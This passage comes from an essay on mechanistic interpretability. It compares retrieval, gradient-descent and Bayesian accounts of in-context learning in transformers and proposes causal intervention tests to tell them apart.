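Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible maps, the researchers aligned this algorithm perfectly with language models whose weights were still random, and less accurately with trained models that were too small to learn the task.

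The alignment failed when the names in the test sentences were different from those used to fit the map. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and a map found from limited data may have memorised the cases. Two safeguards against this are testing on new inputs and allowing only simple maps. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model, and their score rose during training much as the model's accuracy did.

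But restricting the map to linear functions is safe only if the network stores its variables linearly. In Akyürek and colleagues' regression models, a small neural network recovered the fitted weights better than a linear probe did. A linear map might miss weights that the network encodes, while a more flexible map might recover weights that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

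Gibson and colleagues' experiment with Markov chains largely avoids the problem because it needed no fitted map. They moved a whole task vector from one sequence to another, and the model then predicted according to the first sequence's chain. This supports their claim that the vector selects the rule. The experiment doesn't show how the model combined the evidence into that vector, and more than one algorithm might pass a test of how it did so.

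### Predicting new cases and failures

We might choose the most useful explanation. Daniel Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) gives this idea a philosophical basis. Roughly, Dennett counts a pattern as real if using it lets people describe or predict the facts more efficiently than listing them would. By that standard, the better description of in-context learning is the one that correctly predicts more cases and failures that nobody used in constructing it.

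Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar position. They suggest that if an explanation lets us predict and control a network, we may not need it to be the only one. Having two descriptions of one attention layer would then be harmless. The dual form makes it obvious that a test input perpendicular to every context input gets a prediction of zero, since all its scores are zero. The primal form makes it easier to see that a second layer could take another gradient step.

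A description can predict a model's outputs well without being true of its mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls such explanations epistemic, meaning that they are useful rules of thumb but may not be well grounded in reality. It reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about what is really there. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for the change from generalising to memorising is epistemic in this sense, since it predicts a model's outputs without describing its circuits.

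Asking how much a description explains still helps us rule out descriptions that are true of everything. Irie and colleagues point out that the trained matrices that produce an attention layer's queries, keys and values also have a dual form. Applying one of these matrices to a token amounts to retrieval from the training data, and the attention that follows is a second retrieval, this time from the prompt. On this reading, every transformer trained by gradient descent retrieves, whatever it does with its context examples. Dherin and colleagues' equation rewrites the effect of any prompt as a change of weights, so on that reading every prompt causes learning. Both statements are correct, but we can't use either to predict which prompts will work, so neither is a good reason to favour retrieval or learning as the right description.

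### One linear layer

For one linear attention layer, the outputs fit both descriptions equally well, and Marr's framework puts both at the same level. Predictive success can't separate them either, because both formulas predict the same failures. If we triple the inputs, for example, both correctly predict that the layer's answer will be about nine times too large.

Only the causal test can decide between the descriptions, and only if we exclude maps that do the multiplication themselves. In the usual implementation, the layer compares the test input with each example and adds up the results, so the retrieval description describes its steps more literally. Von Oswald and colleagues present the same layer as evidence for learning. They show that its update can equal one gradient step and that training leads to such a layer. But that gradient step is also a kernel sum, so the match can't be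 evidence for learning over retrieval.

### A deep regression model

In a deep trained model, comparing outputs rules out averaging the labels, nearest neighbours and a single gradient step. At the level of computation, the Bayesian description fits large models well on familiar problems. The dispute is about the algorithm, for which those who favour the learning description have a specific proposal.

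Von Oswald and colleagues call transformers that learn by gradient descent in their forward pass mesa-optimizers, meaning optimizers that arise inside a network through training. They contrast this mechanism with associative memory, but add that gradient descent may be only one of many ways in-context learning happens.

The causal test should change the errors that remain after each step, because each layer in the construction replaces the labels with those errors, and no token ever contains the implicit weights. In the toy problem, the first layer predicts 5.5 and leaves errors of −0.5 and −1. The second layer would normally subtract 1.75. If we set the second error to zero before that layer runs, it should subtract only 0.25 and predict 5.25 instead of 3.75. A model that kept using the original labels would have no such errors to change.

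If a trained model passed this test on new prompts, with a simple map, it would be fair to favor the learning description. The second layer lowers the prediction because the values are errors, and "error" is a term from that description. A defender of retrieval could still correctly say that each layer looks up errors and adds them. Akyürek and colleagues probed their models for related quantities without intervening, so their results don't decide which description to favor.

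All the proposed algorithms do less well when judged by reach. They predict that a model's answers will triple when the labels triple, but trained transformers don't do this reliably. Naim's explanation, that the final normalisation limits the output, does better here, and it belongs to Marr's level of implementation. The description that best accounts for a model's successes may therefore do little to help predict its failures.

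### A language model

Prompting a language model with examples gives different outputs from fine-tuning it on the same examples. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that in-context learning is implicit gradient descent, but a few layers could still carry out a smaller learning process.

People who favor the retrieval description can cite circuits, such as the label-copying circuit that Gao traced, and the fact that switching off induction heads hurts performance on patterned sequences. However, switching off a component is a weaker test than replacing its contents, because it shows that the model needs the component but not what information the component carries.

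Arbitrary labels allow a sharper test. Suppose a prompt labels favourable reviews "foo" and unfavourable ones "bar". If the model looks up labels, swapping the stored values of the "foo" and "bar" tokens should reverse its answers, even when we swap them just before the layer that copies them. If earlier layers have already fitted a rule that the model uses instead, a swap at that point should change little. The result could also be mixed, since some layers could copy labels while others apply a rule.

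The Bayesian description can explain a lot here because it treats the examples as evidence about which task the user has in mind. Random labels can do little harm if the rest of the prompt identifies a familiar task. Flipped labels are evidence for an unusual task, so a model should need more of them before it changes its answers, and researchers have observed roughly this. The description doesn't specify which components of the model weigh the evidence.

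The Bayesian description also has trouble with the order of the examples, at least in its simplest form. If the examples are independent, a Bayesian prediction doesn't depend on their order, and neither does a kernel sum, but real language models are sensitive to it. Gradient descent on one example at a time does predict an effect of order, but the effect supports that version of the learning description only if it has the direction and size that version predicts.
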